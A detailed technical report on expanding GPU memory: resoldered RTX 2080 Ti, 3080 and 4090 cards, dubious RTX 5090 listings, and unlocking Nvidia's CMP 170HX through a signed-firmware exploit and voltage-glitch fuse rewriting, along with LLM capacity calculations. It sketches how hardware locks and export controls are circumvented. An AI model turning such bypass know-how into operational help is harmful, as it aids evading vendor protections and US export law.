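The RTX 4090 has 12 memory channels with one 2-gigabyte chip each, for a total of 24 gigabytes. A technician can raise the total with denser chips or with a board that takes chips on both sides, but the number of channels is fixed in the GPU.

| Card | Channels | As sold | Rebuilt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 | 11 × 1 = 11 GB | 11 × 2 = 22 GB | Denser chips |
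| RTX 3080 | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 GB | 20 GB | Denser chips or both sides |
| RTX 4090 | 12 | 12 × 2 = 24 GB | 24 × 2 = 48 GB | Both sides |
| RTX 5090 | 16 | 16 × 2 = 32 GB | 32 × 3 = 96 GB (unconfirmed) | Denser chips and both sides |

The memory's total speed depends on how many data lines its channels have and how fast each line runs. The RTX 4090 has 12 channels of 32 lines, and each line carries 21 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,008 gigabytes per second. Adding a second chip to each channel doesn't increase the speed, because the two chips share the same lines. A reader's table under Tom's Hardware's *Doubling Down* lists 760 gigabytes per second for both an RTX 3080 with ten chips and a hypothetical one with 20.

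The card's firmware, the vBIOS, also has to support the new chips. Small resistors on the board, known as straps, set which memory configuration the vBIOS uses. If Nvidia's signed vBIOS already has settings for the denser chips, a technician can select them by changing the straps, without altering the file. Otherwise the card needs a different vBIOS that suits both the GPU and the memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti Can Be Modded to Support 22GB*, finding one is the harder part of the job.

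### RTX 2080 Ti: 22 gigabytes for about $500

In May 2021 VIK-on, a Russian repair technician with a YouTube channel, received an RTX 2080 Ti that would not start. An earlier repair attempt by someone else had left it with cut traces and missing components, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2080 Ti Graphics Cards Could Be Modded*. VIK-on fixed the damage and then changed the straps, a method he had already used to take an RTX 3070 from 8 to 16 gigabytes. The RTX 2080 Ti started with settings for 22 gigabytes but was unstable. He had not been able to buy the 2-gigabyte chips, so the firmware was set for more memory than the card had.

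The RTX 2080 Ti uses the same die as the Quadro RTX 8000, a professional card with 48 gigabytes that sold for $10,000. The electronics site xDevs notes that Nvidia disabled one of the gaming card's memory channels and some of its arithmetic units. Fitting new memory chips does not restore that channel, so when a modder known as wxnod put 2-gigabyte chips on both sides of an RTX 2080 Ti board with 12 positions on each side in 2023, the card had 44 gigabytes rather than 48. HotHardware judged in *Modder Upgrades A GeForce RTX 2080 Ti 11GB To 44GB Of VRAM* that the project needed more work. The version that sells has 22 gigabytes.

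The price of a converted card has hardly changed since 2024, when sellers on eBay asked about $500. The news site TweakTown found one at $499 in August 2026. A Japanese shop will convert a customer's own RTX 2080 Ti for $282, or about $25 per added gigabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese repair shop sells GDDR6 VRAM upgrades for $25 per GB*. Notebookcheck attributes the demand to a memory shortage that has made most cards with more than 20 gigabytes much more expensive. Workshops get the 2-gigabyte chips for the conversions from retired mining cards.

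### RTX 3080: a version Nvidia built but did not sell

Club386's *Chinese brand Fengpo launches RTX 3080 20GB card* explains that a workshop can bring an RTX 3080 to 20 gigabytes either by replacing its memory chips with denser ones or by filling the empty positions on the back, depending on the board. Fengpo sells the modified card in its own retail box. In August 2026, TweakTown reported listings for 20-gigabyte RTX 3080s based on a wide range of makes and models.

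Nvidia had considered the same capacity for the RTX 3080 Ti. It never released the 20-gigabyte version, but a few engineering samples have reached collectors. One owner raised his sample's power draw from about 390 watts to as much as 555, and the memory chips on the back of the board reached around 100°C and caused errors on the screen. Tom's Hardware's *Modder pushes rare 20GB RTX 3080 Ti past 550W* says the cooler came from the ordinary card and was not designed to cool memory on that side. With extra heatsinks and a fan, the chips still reached 94°C. Few owners would push a card that hard, but any workshop that puts memory on the back has to cool it somehow.

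### RTX 4090: a new board

The RTX 4090 uses GDDR6X memory, which comes in chips of at most 2 gigabytes, according to Westphal (2026) in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 mit 96 GByte VRAM kursiert in China*. The card already had chips of that size, so doubling its memory took 24 chips rather than 12 denser ones. The normal board has only 12 positions, all on one side.

Chinese workshops solved this by moving the GPU to another board. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes a card that a Russian YouTuber took apart. Its board looked much like those of the RTX 30 series, where the RTX 3090 had 12 memory positions on each side. HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* describes how VIK-on later did the conversion himself, soldering a GPU and memory chips onto a Chinese-made board with firmware for 48 gigabytes already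 installed. Cards of this generation reject an altered vBIOS, so Nvidia had probably signed this firmware for one of its own two-sided boards, although its origin is unclear. An upgrade kit costs about $142 in China, according to Tom's Hardware, but the workshop also needs a working GPU and spare memory chips.

Law (2025) reported that by March 2025 Chinese online marketplaces were offering 48-gigabyte versions of the RTX 4090, a card that Nvidia could no longer send to China without a licence. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* describes a liquid-cooled one. According to Overclock3D's *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D*, Chinese cloud companies have put 48-gigabyte versions of the RTX 4090 D, the slower model for China, and 32-gigabyte versions of the RTX 4080 SUPER into their servers. Some data centres then had too many, and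 3DTested's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports second-hand prices of up to $5,500 for the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 D. In August 2026 TweakTown wrote that 32-gigabyte RTX 4080s now looked like a regular part of the Chinese second-hand market.

### RTX 5090: listings but no test

On 11 September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reported that a Shenzhen manufacturer, Suqiao, was offering an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes of memory for $3,888. Such a card is technically possible, since Nvidia's own RTX PRO 6000 uses the same GB202 die with 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 memory, in 32 chips of 3 gigabytes each.

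The listings are less convincing. Westphal noticed that they specify GDDR6X memory, although the RTX 5090 uses GDDR7, and give a data rate that fits the still older GDDR6. A board with 32 positions for memory chips would hold only 64 gigabytes of GDDR6X. Ernicke, in *96 GB statt 32 GB*, found offers from several Chinese dealers but no detailed test and no photograph of a board that would prove the capacity. Some product pages also listed the original 32 gigabytes.

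The price is another reason for doubt. It was 35% below the US price of an ordinary RTX 5090, which puts the ordinary card at about $6,000. A workshop that paid that much for a card, moved its GPU to a new board and bought 32 memory chips during a shortage would lose more than $2,000 on each sale, so it would need a far cheaper source of GPUs to make money.

An earlier offer of an RTX 5090 with 128 gigabytes, at about $13,200, included a screenshot showing the full capacity. The card would need 32 chips of 4 gigabytes each. No manufacturer sold such chips at the time, so Wccftech suspected a hoax or a very unusual board in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 128 GB GPU Spotted*. TweakTown's *4GB and 6GB GDDR7 chips could enable 192GB workstation GPUs by 2027-28* (2026) reports a leaker's forecast that 4-gigabyte chips are at least a year away.

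Doubling the RTX 5080's 16 gigabytes of memory is simpler, because it requires only a second set of ordinary 2-gigabyte chips. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s RTX 5080 Is Now Being Sold in a “Chunky” 32GB VRAM*, relays reports that Chinese sellers already offer the 32-gigabyte version.

### Why HBM cannot be replaced this way

None of this helps the owner of an A100 or H100, because their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is inside the GPU's package. A GDDR chip has fewer than 300 contacts, far enough apart that a skilled technician with hot air and a microscope can replace it. The A100's five HBM stacks use 5,120 data lines, compared with 384 for all the memory on an RTX 4090. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many, so the stacks and the GPU die sit side by side on a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring. The contacts under a stack are roughly a twentieth of a millimetre apart, and the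 factory fills the gaps around them with resin.

To replace an HBM stack, a workshop would have to free it from the resin without cracking the silicon underneath or damaging the GPU a fraction of a millimetre away. It would then need chip-packaging equipment to attach the new stack. A workshop can still move the whole package to another board, but the memory capacity stays the same. The only extra HBM an owner can get is memory already inside the package. The CMP 170HX mining card, for example, has disabled stacks, and a software change exposed 64 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*.

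### Which models fit

A language model's parameters, also called weights, take up

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight. Users often compress the weights to 8 or 4 bits each, which loses some quality. The card also has to store data about the conversation in progress. If this data takes 4 gigabytes, a 24-gigabyte card has 20 left for the weights and a 48-gigabyte card has 44.

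| Parameters | Size at 8 bits | Size at 4 bits | Fits in 24 GB | Fits in 48 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | At 8 or 4 bits | At 8 or 4 bits |
| 32 billion | 32 GB | 16 GB | At 4 bits | At 8 or 4 bits |
| 70 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | No | At 4 bits |
| 120 billion | 120 GB | 60 GB | No | No |

Real 4-bit formats need slightly more space because they also store scaling factors, but this does not change any of the entries.

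The rebuilt card can run the 70-billion-parameter model much faster than the 24-gigabyte card. It must read all 35 gigabytes of the model for every token, which takes 0.035 seconds at 1,008 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 29 tokens per second. With the 24-gigabyte card, 15 gigabytes would have to stay in the host computer's memory. Fetching them over the PCIe connection at 31.5 gigabytes per second would take almost half a second per token, limiting the card to about two tokens per second. Some programs have the computer's main processor handle that part of the model instead, which is faster but still slow.

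The 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on both cards and runs equally fast on each. The rebuild does not add SMs or make the memory faster. It also does not add NVLink, which the RTX 3080, 4090 and 5090 all lack. Two ordinary RTX 4090s would have the same 48 gigabytes in total and twice the arithmetic speed, but they would have to exchange data over PCIe.

A rebuild can make the memory slower. Ernicke's *Nvidia baute sie nie* describes a Brazilian modder who made a 16-gigabyte RTX 3070 Ti by moving the card's GPU to an RTX 3070 board. He doubled the memory but had to switch from GDDR6X to slower GDDR6.

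### What an independent test found

The German magazine PC Games Hardware borrowed a 22-gigabyte RTX 2080 Ti from a reader and compared it with the 11-gigabyte original. TechSpot's *The 22GB GeForce RTX 2080 Ti mod is a fix*, published in November 2026, summarises the results. The magazine tested nine games chosen for their unusually high memory use. At 1440p, only two needed more than 11 gigabytes, and in those the original card was about 20% slower and stuttered. At 4K with artificially generated extra frames, *Flight Simulator 2024* ran at 30 frames per second on the original card and 52 on the converted one, and another game that always crashed on the original ran on the converted card.

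The magazine also ran an AI job in which a language model rewrote a prompt and an image generator then drew the picture. In the most demanding version, the extra memory saved more than 200 seconds. But an RTX 5070 Ti with only 16 gigabytes finished the same job in about 85 seconds. The newer card can calculate directly with 8-bit numbers, while the RTX 2080 Ti has to use 16-bit ones, which take up twice the memory. By the formula above, 16 gigabytes hold 16 billion parameters at 8 bits, but 22 gigabytes hold only 11 billion at 16 bits. Storing the weights in compressed form and expanding them just before each calculation would narrow this gap.

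### The repair shops and their claims

The hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan for a documentary in August 2025, later published in writing as *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). It found independent repair shops that salvage chips from the dead boards of export-controlled cards and add memory by hand. One technician considered it routine to remove a GPU from its board and replace the solder balls underneath. Gamers Nexus does not count these shops as part of the smuggling trade, since they repair whatever customers bring in. It also spoke to a buyer in the United States who removes GPUs from graphics cards and ships them to Chinese companies, in violation of US law.

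Larger operations now do this work in factories. Wccftech reported that Chinese companies move GPUs from new RTX 5090s to boards with coolers suited to servers, then retest the cards and ship them to businesses.

These accounts, together with VIK-on's conversion and the teardown, are good evidence that workshops can build the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 and that some do so routinely. The evidence for larger versions is much weaker. TechSpot reported a web developer's claim that he had seen a 96-gigabyte RTX 4090 in a Shenzhen factory while trading in his own card for a 48-gigabyte one. An employee told him it was still in testing. To reach 96 gigabytes with 24 memory positions, the card would have needed 4-gigabyte GDDR6X chips, which are twice the largest size available.

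There is little evidence about how long the converted cards last. At least 38 buyers told eBay that the $499 RTX 2080 Ti worked as advertised, but people tend to leave such feedback soon after delivery. PC Games Hardware warned that bad soldering can cause faults that appear only weeks later. The memory chips may also have spent years in a mining machine. The manufacturer's warranty generally does not cover a card that someone else has resoldered, so the buyer depends on the seller, who may be in another country.

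Some sellers are dishonest. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, June 2026) describes a card whose GPU was a piece of plastic with a production date of 2030 and whose memory did not work.

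## 2021 to August 2026: a mining card restored by software

The CMP 170HX package already contains several times more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than programs could originally use, so an owner can get more memory without soldering on chips. Until June 2026, however, owners could only work around the card's limits.

### What the miners were paying for

Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia CMP 170HX cryptomining flagship listed at US$4,500*, described a 250-watt card with 8 gigabytes of memory and 4,480 arithmetic units grouped into 70 streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Nvidia also sold a version with 10 gigabytes.

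Miners wanted the card for its memory speed. To check one possible answer to Ethereum's puzzle, a card reads 64 blocks of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes, from a table of about 4 gigabytes. Xing lists the CMP 170HX at 164 million checks per second, which requires reading about 1,343 gigabytes per second. The memory's theoretical maximum is 1,493 gigabytes per second, and the most niconiconi measured was 1,355, so the card mined about as fast as its memory allowed.

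The table fits into 8 gigabytes and the puzzle uses only integers, so Nvidia could hide most of the memory and slow down arithmetic on fractions without slowing mining. It did not slow down integer arithmetic. niconiconi measured 12.5 trillion integer operations per second, 62.5% of an A100's speed, which is about what you would expect from a card with 70 SMs compared with the A100's 108.

The other restrictions affected almost all other users. Nvidia had limited FP32 fused multiply-add (FMA) to 0.39 TFLOPS and cut 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) from 6.3 TFLOPS to 0.18. The tensor cores seemed to do nothing useful. The PCIe connection moved 0.85 gigabytes per second, and the board lacked the parts for NVLink. The card drew only about 60 watts in an ordinary stress test, and niconiconi at first suspected a hardware fault.

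### How far the FMA workaround went

Rewriting a program to avoid FMA raised FP32 speed to 6.25 TFLOPS. Whether that was enough depended on how much arithmetic the program does for each byte it reads, because its speed cannot exceed the lower of two limits:

- the chip's peak arithmetic speed
- memory speed × operations per byte

With memory bandwidth of 1,355 gigabytes per second, arithmetic rather than memory limits a program's speed above 0.29 operations per byte with FMA, or above 4.6 without it. niconiconi's own program, a simulation of electromagnetic waves, does about 0.25, so memory was its bottleneck even on the restricted card and it needed no changes. The fluid simulation FluidX3D does 1.7, between the two thresholds, which is why removing the FMAs more than tripled its speed. Large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training an AI model, do far more than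 4.6 operations per byte and stayed slow.

Splitting each FMA into two instructions halved FP64 speed to 0.09 TFLOPS, because Nvidia had slowed every 64-bit instruction, not just FMA.

Xing tested the workaround on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model small enough to fit in 8 gigabytes of memory. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer one token at a time, at a rate that depends mostly on memory speed. Xing estimated an unrestricted card's performance by scaling down an A100's results in proportion to the number of SMs for the first stage and memory speed for the second.

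Even without FMA, the card processed prompts at only 14 to 45% of the estimated speed. It generated answers at 50 to 78% of the estimated speed when the model's weights were compressed. The workaround more than tripled the speed in the best case, but it didn't help the uncompressed 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the model.

PyTorch, a framework that many AI developers use, was a bigger problem. Simple test programs reached almost 50 TFLOPS in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia had not restricted, but PyTorch reached only about 6.3. Fixing this would have meant changing FMA code throughout PyTorch's huge codebase, and Xing was not sure that would work.

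### Jon Pry's paper

In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*. He had found a memory-safety error in signed Falcon firmware that let a card's owner override the fuse settings without changing the fuses.

*Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese site King of Computer Media (KOCPC), reports that Pry restored the arithmetic speed of the active SMs and made the hidden memory available. He also moved the PCIe connection up one generation, which doubles the speed of each lane.

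Pry could not get PCIe to run at its third generation or above, and he suspected that fuses control calibration values the connection needs. He also could not turn on the memory's built-in error correction. According to King of Computer Media, Pry says he found no way to do either, without claiming that none exists. Owners who want all 16 PCIe lanes still have to solder on the missing components.

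The software unlock also left 58 of the die's 128 SMs off. Owners' measurements match a chip with 70 SMs running at full speed.

King of Computer Media says, without giving a source, that Nvidia had called the restrictions permanent because they were in fuses. The fuses did stay unchanged. The overriding values survive a GPU reset or a new driver installation, but they are presumably lost when the card loses power, so that it starts as a mining card again.

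In September, Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a hacker conference in Darmstadt, also reported unlocking the card's full speed and 64 gigabytes, but attributed the limits to the vBIOS rather than the fuses. Krohn's group based this conclusion on installing several versions of the CMP 170HX's vBIOS on an engineering sample of the A100. The experiment is good evidence that the vBIOS can limit speed and memory. It doesn't rule out that the mining card's fuses do so as well, since an engineering sample may have different fuse settings from a card sold to customers. Nvidia had used two layers of limits before, on the GeForce 6800.

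Nvidia can correct the error in new firmware, but owners of cards already sold can keep using the old version unless the cards have rollback protection.

The paper also matters for confidential computing, a service some cloud companies offer in which the hardware protects a customer's data and AI models even from whoever runs the server. On Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips, this protection relies on the same kind of highly privileged firmware. Pry's attack on a GA100 shows that firmware with a valid signature can still contain an error, though it doesn't show that the H100 or Blackwell chips contain the same one.

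### Why the 8-gigabyte card has more memory

By August, owners could use a free program by the developer Amogh Munikote that changes Nvidia's Linux driver. Tom's Hardware reported that the program raised the 8-gigabyte card's memory to 64 gigabytes, but the 10-gigabyte card's to only 40. The site compared the discovery to that of the Phenom II's hidden cores.

This is likely because Nvidia used different memory stacks. An HBM stack has 1,024 data lines. The 8-gigabyte card has a 4,096-line connection, so it uses four stacks and makes 2 gigabytes of each available. The 10-gigabyte card would then use five.

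| | 8 GB card | 10 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks in use | 4 | 5 |
| Visible in each stack | 2 GB | 2 GB |
| Usable in each stack after the unlock | 16 GB | 8 GB |
| Total after the unlock | 64 GB | 40 GB |

The first A100 had five 8-gigabyte memory stacks, and a later version had five 16-gigabyte stacks, for a total of 80 gigabytes. The 8-gigabyte mining card appears to have the larger stacks. This would also explain why Kate puts its physical memory at about 80 gigabytes, which includes a fifth stack that the software unlock does not reach.

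Reports of 80 gigabytes on the 10-gigabyte card are much less certain. King of Computer Media writes that Pry expanded a card from 10 to 80 gigabytes and checked the result by writing different values to all the addresses and reading them back. This is a strong test because it would catch two addresses that share a memory cell. But *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that when owners used an experimental setting to make the card show 80 gigabytes, programs hung or gave errors once they used more than about 40. Kate also puts the card's physical memory at about 40 gigabytes. A few cards may have larger memory stacks, but a buyer should expect 40 gigabytes.

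Even 64 gigabytes may not work on every 8-gigabyte card. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* mentions some that were stable only at lower capacities. *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* describes a July test of eight rented, unlocked cards. The test compared every byte of each card's 64 gigabytes with what it had written, and all eight cards passed. Eight passes can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 30%, and whoever rented out the cards may already have removed any bad ones.

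### The mistaken 94 TFLOPS

King of Computer Media also reports that FP32 speed rose from 0.39 to 94 TFLOPS, "approximately 31 times", but 31 times 0.39 is about 12, and 94 is 241 times 0.39. Even a GA100 with all 128 SMs could reach only 23.1 TFLOPS at the card's clock rate. The correct figure is the 12.6 TFLOPS that the forum user measured.

The figure of 94 may be a misplaced tensor-core result. According to the same article, tensor-core speed rose about 15-fold. niconiconi had measured 6.2 TFLOPS on the restricted card with a test set to use the tensor cores, and 15 times that is 93.

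### What owners measured

The forum user tested the cards with PyTorch, so the results show how fast they run ordinary AI software without special changes. The table gives speeds in TFLOPS and includes the theoretical speed of an A100.

| Arithmetic | CMP 170HX as sold | Unlocked | Maximum for 70 SMs | A100 maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.39 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 19.5 |
| 16-bit | about 6.3 | 162.7 | 202 | 312 |
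| FP64 | about 0.2 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 19.5 |

The last two rows assume that the program uses the tensor cores. For AI, the most important change is in 16-bit arithmetic, where PyTorch became about 26 times as fast. The unlocked card reached 81% of its theoretical maximum, and large multiplications on an A100 usually fall short of that card's maximum too. Krohn's "full 200 TFLOPS" is the theoretical value for 70 SMs.

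Arithmetic on 8-bit integers did not recover in the same way. The user measured 44 trillion operations per second, when 70 SMs with working tensor cores should manage about 400. The ordinary arithmetic units can process four 8-bit multiplications at a time, which gives

70 × 64 × 4 × 2 × 1.41 billion = 50.5 trillion

The measured speed is a little below this, so the tensor cores probably still contributed nothing to 8-bit work. The user advised others to compress a model's weights to 4 bits but keep the calculations in 16-bit numbers.

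Another benchmark makes the unlock look less useful than it is, because it measures a type of arithmetic that Nvidia had never restricted: 16-bit arithmetic without the tensor cores. In this test by Kate, which Popular AI cites, a software-unlocked card reached 50.1 TFLOPS and an A100 reached 72.5, mainly because the A100 has more SMs. Xing had found almost the same speed as the unlocked card's on a card that nobody had unlocked.

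### Running AI models over a slow connection

An unlocked card with 64 gigabytes can hold a 70-billion-parameter language model at 4 bits and still have room for long conversations. On the 40-gigabyte card, the same model leaves only about 5 gigabytes for everything else. The 64-gigabyte card's memory speed limits the model to about 43 tokens per second, compared with 29 on the rebuilt 48-gigabyte RTX 4090.

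The PCIe connection hardly matters while the model is running on one card, but it makes loading slow. At about 1 gigabyte per second, filling 64 gigabytes takes over a minute, compared with about two seconds on an A100. Pry's change to the PCIe generation would halve the card's loading time.

Splitting a model across several cards is harder without NVLink. The forum user's eight cards had 512 gigabytes of memory in total. The tests included GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters that uses 40 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 372 gigabytes and would have to be split across at least six of the cards.

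The performance of such a group of cards depends on how the owner divides the model among them. Suppose a model has 80 layers and passes 16 kilobytes per token from each layer to the next. For a 4,000-token prompt, that is about 65 megabytes per layer.

- **Ten layers on each card:** the data moves between cards seven times. At 0.85 gigabytes per second, this takes about half a second in total.
- **Every layer split across all eight cards:** with this method, tensor parallelism, the cards typically exchange results twice per layer, or 160 times. This takes at least 12 seconds.

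The first method also suits writing the answer, since transfers add only about a tenth of a millisecond per token. But the cards take turns, so with a single user, seven of the eight are idle at any moment. The model can use the memory of all eight cards, but it runs at roughly the speed of one. Serving several users at once can keep more cards busy.

An owner who solders on the missing PCIe components and runs the card at PCIe 2.0 gets about 8 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the transfers in the second method would take a little over one second, which may be acceptable for some uses. An A100 has almost four times that speed over PCIe alone, and it also has NVLink.

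### From electronic waste to $1,500

In 2023, after Ethereum mining had ended, niconiconi found used cards in China for $400 to $500. By 2026, Digital Citizen reported that they had recently sold for about $100 to $200. The unlock drove prices back up within weeks. In early August, King of Computer Media reported prices of 3,000 to 4,000 yuan in China, or roughly $400 to $550, and about $1,500 on eBay. Digital Citizen found some listings at $1,200 to $2,000. *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (MPAK, 2026), a Russian report, put the increase at about tenfold.

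The higher figures are mostly asking prices, which sellers do not always get. On 18 August, Tom's Hardware still called the CMP 170HX a $250 card. The gap between prices in China and on eBay also suggests that the price had not settled.

At $150, an 8-gigabyte card that unlocks fully costs a little over $2 per usable gigabyte of memory. At $1,500, it costs about $23 per gigabyte, nearly the same as the converted 22-gigabyte RTX 2080 Ti at $499. The mining card has much faster memory, but the buyer takes on more risk. The 10-gigabyte version, with 40 usable gigabytes, would cost about $38 per gigabyte at $1,500.

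Supply cannot grow to meet demand, because Nvidia no longer makes the card. Xing estimated that the company sold between 12,000 and 37,000 cards. This is a rough guess. Xing assumed that the CMP 170HX accounted for 10 to 30% of the $550 million in reported revenue from mining products, and divided that share by a price of $4,500.

King of Computer Media warned that some sellers were using news of the unlock to raise prices on cards they had not unlocked, or that could not be unlocked. At the time, nobody had published independent tests of how stable the cards were over months of use. The card also has no fans and relies on a server's strong airflow, which is too loud for most homes. niconiconi installed a water-cooling block made for the 40-gigabyte A100, which also fits this card and cost about $100 in China. Good cooling matters more once the card is unlocked, because programs that used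 to draw 60 watts can now draw far more of the 250 watts Nvidia designed it for.

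## November 2026: permanent fuse settings changed by the owner

The software unlock did not turn on 58 of the CMP 170HX's 128 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) or the fifth memory stack in the 8-gigabyte version. In September 2026, Krohn still described 64 gigabytes as all the card's usable memory. On 10 November, Kate reported that she had turned on the fifth stack and most of the 58 SMs by writing new fuses. Because fuses are permanent, her cards keep these settings when they lose power.

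### How blowing a fuse can remove a restriction

As Kate points out, permanent fuses protect a product only if blowing more of them can never give the owner anything extra. Nvidia's design fails this condition because, for several functions of the GA100, blowing more fuses loosens a restriction.

In the invented example from the section on fuses, the mask 00100100 turned off group 3, which was faulty, and group 6, which worked. Suppose the chip also has unused fuses that can hold a correction to the mask, and someone stores 00100000 in them. If the chip keeps a group off whenever either number has a 1 for that group, no correction can turn group 6 on. But if the chip uses the correction instead of the mask, group 6 comes on, even though its fuse is still blown.

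The GA100's real settings are more complicated, but some work like the second design. Popular AI describes the new fuses as one-time records that re-enable working hardware.

A maker can have good reasons to allow such corrections. A test may have wrongly marked a good unit as faulty, or the maker may decide to sell a die as a different product. Nvidia's Tegra X2, a processor used in cars, has fuses that hold small patches for its built-in start-up program, according to *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021). These patches let Nvidia fix serious bugs in the program, which cannot otherwise be changed.

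Corrections to a chip's fuse settings are safe only if nobody but the manufacturer can write them. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, the GA100 has 16,384 fuses, some of which block further changes on a finished card. Kate got past this block with fault injection. A brief drop in the supply voltage during start-up can make the circuit that controls the fuses misread its protection settings and accept new values. The fuse changes are permanent, so each card needs only one successful attempt.

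### What worked on the modified cards

Kate examined ten 8-gigabyte cards. Nine had 80 gigabytes of working memory and the tenth had 64, no more than the free software already provided. The missing 16 gigabytes are the capacity of one memory stack, which was probably faulty. Kate checked the memory by writing data across it and reading it back, and by running vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve language models to users.

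Ernicke cautions in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that the result may not hold for every card. If only 60% of all 8-gigabyte cards had 80 working gigabytes, a sample of ten would still contain nine or more such cards about one time in 20. The true share is therefore probably above 60%, but a buyer can't assume it is 90%.

Ernicke also leaves open whether Nvidia disabled parts of a particular card because of defects, to separate its products, or both. Kate found about 120 to 126 working SMs per die, while the card as sold uses 70, so about 50 to 56 of the 58 disabled SMs worked. Based on SM count alone, Nvidia could have sold any of these dies as an A100, which needs 108. But Nvidia may have used stricter tests, for example at higher temperatures, so an SM that works for an owner might not have passed at the factory.

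Defects may still have influenced which dies became mining cards. By the rough calculation at the start of this report, nearly half of all GA100 dies should have no defects, so a random selection should have included some with all 128 SMs working. If each defect ruins a pair of SMs, Kate's range corresponds to one to four defects per die. Nvidia therefore probably used its weaker dies for the mining card and then disabled far more than it had to, unless the real defect rate was much higher than the published one.

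Kate also restored the NVLink connections between cards. Nvidia's diagnostic tool listed 12 active links between two of her cards, as many as an A100 has. At the A100's normal speed, they would carry 600 gigabytes per second in total, counting both directions, but the listing does not show their speed. Antipov reports that, besides changing the fuses, Kate had to modify the board and get past a firmware check to make NVLink work.

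The same tool still showed the mining card's device number and listed each card as "NVIDIA Graphics Device". A program that looks for an A100 by its device number would not recognise either card.

Kate lists PCIe 4.0, the standard the A100 uses, among the features she could unlock. In her published benchmark run, however, the connection carried only about 12 to 13 gigabytes per second, and the program classified it as PCIe 3.0. The Chinese news report *NVIDIA显卡限制惨遭破解* (华商网, 2026) says that only some of the modified cards regained PCIe 4.0 and NVLink.

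The next table compares niconiconi's measurements of the card as sold, Kate's measurements of a modified card with 124 SMs, and the theoretical figures for an 80-gigabyte A100. The arithmetic speeds exclude tensor cores.

| | As sold | Modified | A100, theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed (reading) | 1,355 GB/s | 1,883 GB/s | 1,935 GB/s |
| PCIe speed | 0.85 GB/s | 13.1 GB/s | 31.5 GB/s |
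| FP32 | 0.39 TFLOPS | 22.8 TFLOPS | 19.5 TFLOPS |
| FP64 | 0.18 TFLOPS | 11.3 TFLOPS | 9.7 TFLOPS |

Going from four memory stacks to five should raise the memory speed by 25%, but the measured increase is 39%. The memory may have been running at a higher clock rate, or the two test programs may not be comparable. Kate's program also measured a write speed of 2,138 gigabytes per second, which is more than the A100's theoretical maximum, so its memory figures may be somewhat too high.

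Kate did not test three functions that the new settings should allow: NVDEC, which decodes video; NVJPG, which decodes images; and MIG, which divides one GPU into several isolated ones. MIG would matter most to a company that rents out parts of a GPU to different customers. Pry had been unable to turn on error correction with software, and a successful memory test does not show whether it is on.

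### "Faster than an A100"

Kate wrote that her cards run about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100. *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) points out that this claim rests on a single benchmark, which measures fused multiply-add (FMA) on 16-bit numbers without the tensor cores. The theoretical speeds below assume that every card runs at 1.41 GHz.

| Card | SMs | Theoretical | Measured | Share reached |
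|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 170HX, software unlock | 70 | 50.5 TFLOPS | 50.1 TFLOPS | 99% |
| CMP 170HX, new fuses | 124 | 89.5 TFLOPS | 85.9 TFLOPS | 96% |
| Retail A100 | 108 | 78.0 TFLOPS | 72.5 TFLOPS | 93% |

The modified card was 1.18 times as fast as the A100 and had 1.15 times as many SMs, so the additional SMs explain most of its lead. A slightly higher clock rate may explain some of the rest, because the card's FP32 result is about 2% above what 124 SMs can deliver at 1.41 GHz. The A100 also fell further short of its theoretical speed than either mining card did, perhaps because it reached its power limit. With a different A100, the lead might have been a little smaller.

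So the result is plausible, but the test covers a kind of arithmetic that matters little for AI. AI programs mostly use the tensor cores, which on an A100 are four times as fast as the units tested. If the tensor cores in all 124 SMs worked equally well, the modified card would reach 358 TFLOPS, compared with the A100's 312.

The software unlock did not restore the tensor cores' speed on 8-bit numbers, so the new fuses may not have either. Kate measured 81 trillion 8-bit operations per second on the modified card, which the ordinary arithmetic units in 124 SMs can reach without the tensor cores. An A100 can do 624 trillion with its tensor cores. Kate's benchmark does not use the tensor cores, so it can't show whether the new fuses removed the limit on their 8-bit speed.

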